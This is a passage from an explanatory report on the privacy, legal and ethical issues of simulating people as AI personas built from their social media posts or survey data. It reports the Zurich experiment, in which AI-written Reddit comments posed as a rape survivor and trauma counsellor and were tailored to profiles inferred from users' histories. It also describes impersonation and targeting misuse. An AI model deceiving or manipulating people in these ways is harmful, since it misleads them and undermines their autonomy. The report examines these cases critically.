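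Fine-tuning a model on users' posts, as Schwager and colleagues did, can leave those users identifiable even if the researchers never release the posts. An outsider can sometimes test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Du and colleagues report that this works much better against fine-tuned models than against the large models they are built from, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and the model is trained on it repeatedly. Training with differential privacy protects against this, but it can make the model worse.

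The remaining option is to keep the personas private and publish only the simulation's totals, but then other researchers can't check or reuse the personas. Wen and Li chose a compromise for their unreleased interviews. They are building a service that runs other people's tests on the texts and controls what comes out. A similar service for personas would also limit the effect of better attackers in the future, because its owner could tighten the rules when a stronger model appears. Nobody can recall a persona set once people have downloaded it. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, named 42 percent of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 percent.

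## What do law, platform rules and research ethics allow?

Most of the posts behind a history-based persona are public, but researchers still face limits on using them. European data protection law covers public posts, platforms restrict by contract what people may do with posts, and ethics committees ask about consent and harm. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee that a study meets the others.

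### When a persona is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to *personal data*, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A persona without a name can still be personal data. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if anyone has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Language models can now identify some people for a few dollars each, so more texts meet this test than a few years ago.

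In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on this question in a case called *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the agency had not told them about this. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court decided three points:

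- A personal opinion relates to its author, so a regulator doesn't have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases, because the codes may really prevent an outsider from identifying the people.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation that collects the data can identify, not on what a later recipient can.

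The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data matches the GDPR's. History-based personas consist largely of opinions, so the first point usually applies to them. The second means that the same persona can have a different status in different hands:

| Who holds it | What they hold | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The team that made the personas | Posts, personas and the list of accounts | Yes |
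| The same team after deleting the posts and the list | Personas only | Yes, if a search could still lead to the authors |
| Another laboratory, under a contract that forbids identification | Personas without revealing details | Possibly not |
| Anyone with an internet connection | Published personas with details like those of the teacher from Eastmere | Probably yes |
| Anyone | Sampled personas drawn from well-protected totals | Normally not |

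In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymisation that adopt this relative approach. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. Another law firm, William Fry, describes two of the draft's criteria. Nobody should be able to link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere, or to draw an inference that is both specific and meaningful. The teacher's persona probably fails the first criterion, because an attacker could match it to a school's staff page. If a dataset fails a criterion, its holder has to analyse whether the failure allows identification in practice.

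### Inferred politics and illness

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveals political opinions, health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, count information that a researcher infers from other data as covered by this prohibition. If the invented boiler fitter were a real, identifiable man, the prohibition would probably cover both his statement "I don't trust either big party" and a model's guess, based on his complaints about buses, at which party he supports.

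In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The prohibition therefore still applies if a model writing a persona wrongly describes an identifiable user as depressed, and the error may also breach the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

The exception that seems to fit social media best is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB sets a high threshold for this, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. In the board's example, psychologists may rely on the exception to study health information on public profiles because the platform keeps users' data private until a user actively chooses otherwise.

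Posts on X, Reddit and Bluesky, by contrast, are normally public from the start, so a researcher can't simply copy the psychologists' reasoning. The board also considers who posted the information and in what context. A video blogger who talks about her own illness has probably made it public, but a friend who posts a photo of her in hospital hasn't done so on her behalf. In another of the board's examples, political scientists may use the opinions that politicians publish on social media. Ordinary users who argue about politics with strangers fall somewhere between these cases.

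Publishing one fact also doesn't make others of the same kind public. Someone who announces their vote has not published their views on abortion. The exception is therefore much easier to defend for a persona that restates what a user wrote than for one that infers what the user left out.

### What the research rules permit

The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom than most other uses. Under the EDPB's draft, researchers may presume that research is compatible with the original purpose of the data collection, though they still need a legal basis. Instead of consent, they can often rely on *legitimate interest*, which means weighing the value of the research against the rights of the people concerned, and commercial research can qualify too. For sensitive data such as political opinions, they can ask for explicit consent or rely on a national law that permits the research, such as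 section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act.

Researchers should still use anonymised data if it serves the purpose, and pseudonymised data otherwise. They also have to inform the people concerned unless this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The psychologists in the EDPB's example contact users through the platform and let them object. This would be easier with 3,000 source accounts than with ten million.

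A researcher may refuse an erasure request only if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one persona from a set of thousands would rarely do that. A user whose deleted posts survive in a persona therefore has a good claim to have that persona removed, if the team can still find it.

Fine-tuning a model on the posts raises further questions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, cover the collection of online data for such training. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines make legitimate interest the most likely legal basis. Consent is practically ruled out, since scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect and can't ask them at scale.

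Researchers outside the EU may also have to comply, because Article 3 extends the regulation to organisations that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

These rules could change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would no longer have counted as personal for one holder just because someone else could identify the person. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes this as the Commission's own interpretation of the SRB judgment and reports that the member states rejected it in February 2026. Their October negotiating position keeps the existing definition, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times,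 2026) reports that the position also clarifies pseudonymisation and adds a definition of scientific research with targeted exemptions.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not settled its position in October, and on 27 November Science Europe, which published the *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, still described the negotiations as upcoming. Science Europe wants the definition to depend on a study's methods, not on its expected contribution to innovation, which would help a simulation study with no practical application.

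### The United States exempts most public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and these typically exclude publicly available information. In California, publicly available information includes anything that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. The California law also covers only businesses, mostly large ones. A university that builds personas from public posts therefore falls outside it, both because the posts are public and because the university is not a business.

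Inferences are less clearly exempt. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose its inferences about a consumer on request, even those drawn from public information that is itself exempt. A company that guesses someone's income from public posts and writes it into a persona could therefore have to show that person the guess.

Under the Common Rule, the U.S. federal regulation for research on people, a *human subject* is someone with whom researchers interact or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. Public posts are usually not private, so many university review boards don't examine studies of them. But the definition also covers people about whom researchers "generate" identifiable private information. Researchers arguably do this when they use a model to infer an undisclosed pregnancy from a user's posts.

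The same project can need a legal basis, a notice to users and a risk assessment in Germany, but no review in Ohio. Personas like Synthia's are easy to share across borders, so the stricter rules may apply once a European laboratory downloads them.

### What X, Reddit and Bluesky allow

X has the strictest terms of the three. Its terms of service prohibit scraping without written consent and set damages of $15,000 for every million posts viewed or collected in a day beyond the permitted amount. Since June 2025, its developer agreement has also barred using posts obtained through its official interface to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model". The X posts that Schwager and colleagues used for fine-tuning date from 2023 or earlier, but a new project that fine-tunes a model on X posts would have to take the clause into account.

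X's developer policy also forbids inferring a user's health, politics, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, although it allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. A persona that describes an X user as a conservative Catholic would break this rule even if nobody published it.

European law partly overrides platforms' restrictions on data access. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data for studies of risks such as disinformation. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had obstructed this access. The right covers only research on such risks in the EU, so it might cover a simulation of polarisation but not one of shopping habits.

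Reddit lets researchers apply for access to its data for non-commercial work. The terms for its official interface forbid training a model on posts without permission from the rights holders, usually the users who wrote them. Reddit and X require developers to delete stored posts that users have removed, but neither company explains in its rules how this requirement applies to personas.

Bluesky is much more open because it broadcasts public posts in a live stream that anyone can record. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used this stream for Synthia and state that they complied with the platform's terms. Bluesky has promised not to train generative AI on its users' posts, but it can't hold others to that promise.

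### Disputes over scraping

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit based the case on its user agreement and on unfair competition, not on copyright, because users keep the rights to their posts. It also argued that licensed companies receive a signal when a user deletes a post, and that Anthropic received none. Anthropic disputed the claims.

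In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, which it accused of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit had created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and found its content in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites discussions and does not train models on them.

Earlier US court decisions had given scrapers some protection. A federal appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn pages probably doesn't violate the federal law against hacking, although the scraping company later lost to LinkedIn on a breach-of-contract claim. In 2024, judges rejected claims by Meta and X against the data company Bright Data. In Meta's case, the judge found that its terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. A researcher who has accepted a platform's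 terms to get an account or official access is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who scrapes without logging in.

In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI company Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. He had collected them through the official stream, but many users were furious. He withdrew the dataset within days and acknowledged that he had violated principles of transparency and consent. Other people then uploaded larger collections.

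In 2025, Bluesky proposed letting users signal whether they accept the use of their posts for generative AI or in bulk datasets. The signals would work like the instructions that websites give to search engines, which some programs follow and others ignore. A pipeline could respect them with little extra work by skipping the accounts of users who object.

### Did anyone agree to be simulated?

People who consider public posts fair to use point out that historians and journalists use public statements without asking permission. Asking for consent is also impractical with hundreds of thousands of authors, and it might make the results worse, because people who answer such requests differ from those who ignore them. A study that reports only that 40 percent of a simulated population supports a policy seems unlikely to harm any one user. Rahimzadeh and colleagues likewise describe Synthia as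 a tool for simulating populations and subgroups, not for reconstructing individuals.

Michael Zimmer examined this defence in *"But the data is already public"* (2010), after researchers released the Facebook profiles of some 1,700 students at an unnamed American college. Zimmer identified the college as Harvard from the accompanying description alone. He also objected more broadly that people share information with a particular audience in mind, and that moving it elsewhere can wrong them even if anyone could already access it.

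Users seem to agree more with Zimmer than with the researchers. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few knew that researchers could use their tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers depended heavily on context, such as who was doing the research and on what topic.

Simulation goes further than the research in that survey, because a persona gives new answers in someone's voice, on subjects they may never have mentioned. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the X users in their study "did not provide explicit informed consent" to models replicating how they communicate, and consider this a concern even though the posts were public.

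The Association of Internet Researchers suggests in *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020) that researchers who can't ask everyone in a large dataset for consent can instead ask the people they want to quote before publishing their words. A released persona resembles a quotation more than a statistic, since it describes one person at length. By this standard, the argument about group results justifies using personas that are never released, but not publishing the persona set.

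Interview studies avoid most of the problem. Park and colleagues paid their participants, who knew and agreed that researchers would build simulations from their interviews. The researchers also restricted access to the individual simulations and planned to give wider access only to aggregate answers. The participants' consent covers what they chose to tell an interviewer, whereas a posting history may include things its author regrets or has forgotten. But long interviews are expensive, and the sample includes only people willing to do them.

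The EDPB's draft allows *broad consent* to an area of research, with extra safeguards, and *dynamic consent*, in which people decide on each project as it comes up. Platform users could donate their histories under either kind of consent, and the researcher could then ask their age instead of guessing it.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their knowledge. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

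For one group of comments, a model inferred the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the person to be persuaded from their posting history. Another model then tailored the argument to this profile. According to the researchers' draft, 18 percent of these comments changed the person's mind, compared with 17 percent of untailored AI comments and about 3 percent of comments by people. The profiles therefore made almost no measurable difference. The researchers also falsely stated in the prompt that the users had given informed consent.

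The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment for harm, that telling people in advance would have spoiled the test, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the study.

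The Zurich experiment combined deception with profiling, and most of the outrage concerned the deception. But its profiling step is the same as in a persona pipeline. The researchers used the traits they inferred about a person to influence that person, which a simulation normally does not do. An ethics committee that approves a simulation should therefore ask where the profiles will go afterwards.

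### Impersonation and targeting

Schwager and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method. An attacker could train a model to write in the style of real users and flood a discussion with posts that seem to come from many different people. The attacker would not have to break into any accounts, because the fine-tuned models needed only five to ten examples per user. The attacker could also attribute fabricated posts to a particular person, and that person's friends might believe the posts were real.

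The other misuse is targeting. Someone with a persona of a voter can try out a hundred messages on it in private and send the real person the one that worked best. Tailoring had a weak effect in the Zurich test, which suggests that targeting may persuade people little more than a generally good argument would, but the test covered only one forum and models from 2024.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues' licence for Synthia prohibits deceptive and manipulative uses. It restrains honest users and gives the team grounds to object to misuse, but it is unlikely to deter propagandists.

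### Survey licences and groups that nobody asked

Sampled personas raise fewer questions about individuals, but survey data also has conditions of use. Users of the American National Election Studies promise to use the data only for research or statistics and not to use any respondent's identity they discover. The World Values Survey allows non-profit use and forbids passing on the data files. The European Social Survey permits non-commercial use and requires anyone who shares adapted data to use the same licence.

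These conditions were written before simulations existed, and it is partly unclear how they apply to personas. A persona that restates a respondent's answers one by one is hard to distinguish from a copy of that respondent's row in the data, so publishing it may amount to redistributing the survey. A company that sells simulated respondents built from such rows would probably breach a non-commercial licence. Sending the rows to a commercial model provider also passes them to a third party, so researchers should check whether the licence and the provider's storage rules allow it. NVIDIA avoids most of these problems by building its personas from aggregate statistics, and its licence lets anyone use the personas, even commercially.

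A licence to use data does not settle whether a simulation may represent a group. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models conflicts with the aims of including people in research: representation, inclusion and understanding. For example, a city council could claim to have consulted its disabled residents when it had only queried a model. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people. When prompted to answer as members of a demographic group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders think of the group than to what its members say, and their answers varied too little.

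Personas that protect individuals' privacy can misrepresent a group as easily as any others. For example, someone could quote a simulated poll on conscription against young Korean men even though its personas included almost no conscripts. Members of the group cannot withdraw consent or demand a correction, because no persona depicts any particular member. Researchers can reduce the harm by asking some real members of the group the same questions and by stating, wherever they report a simulated result, that no one in the group gave these answers.
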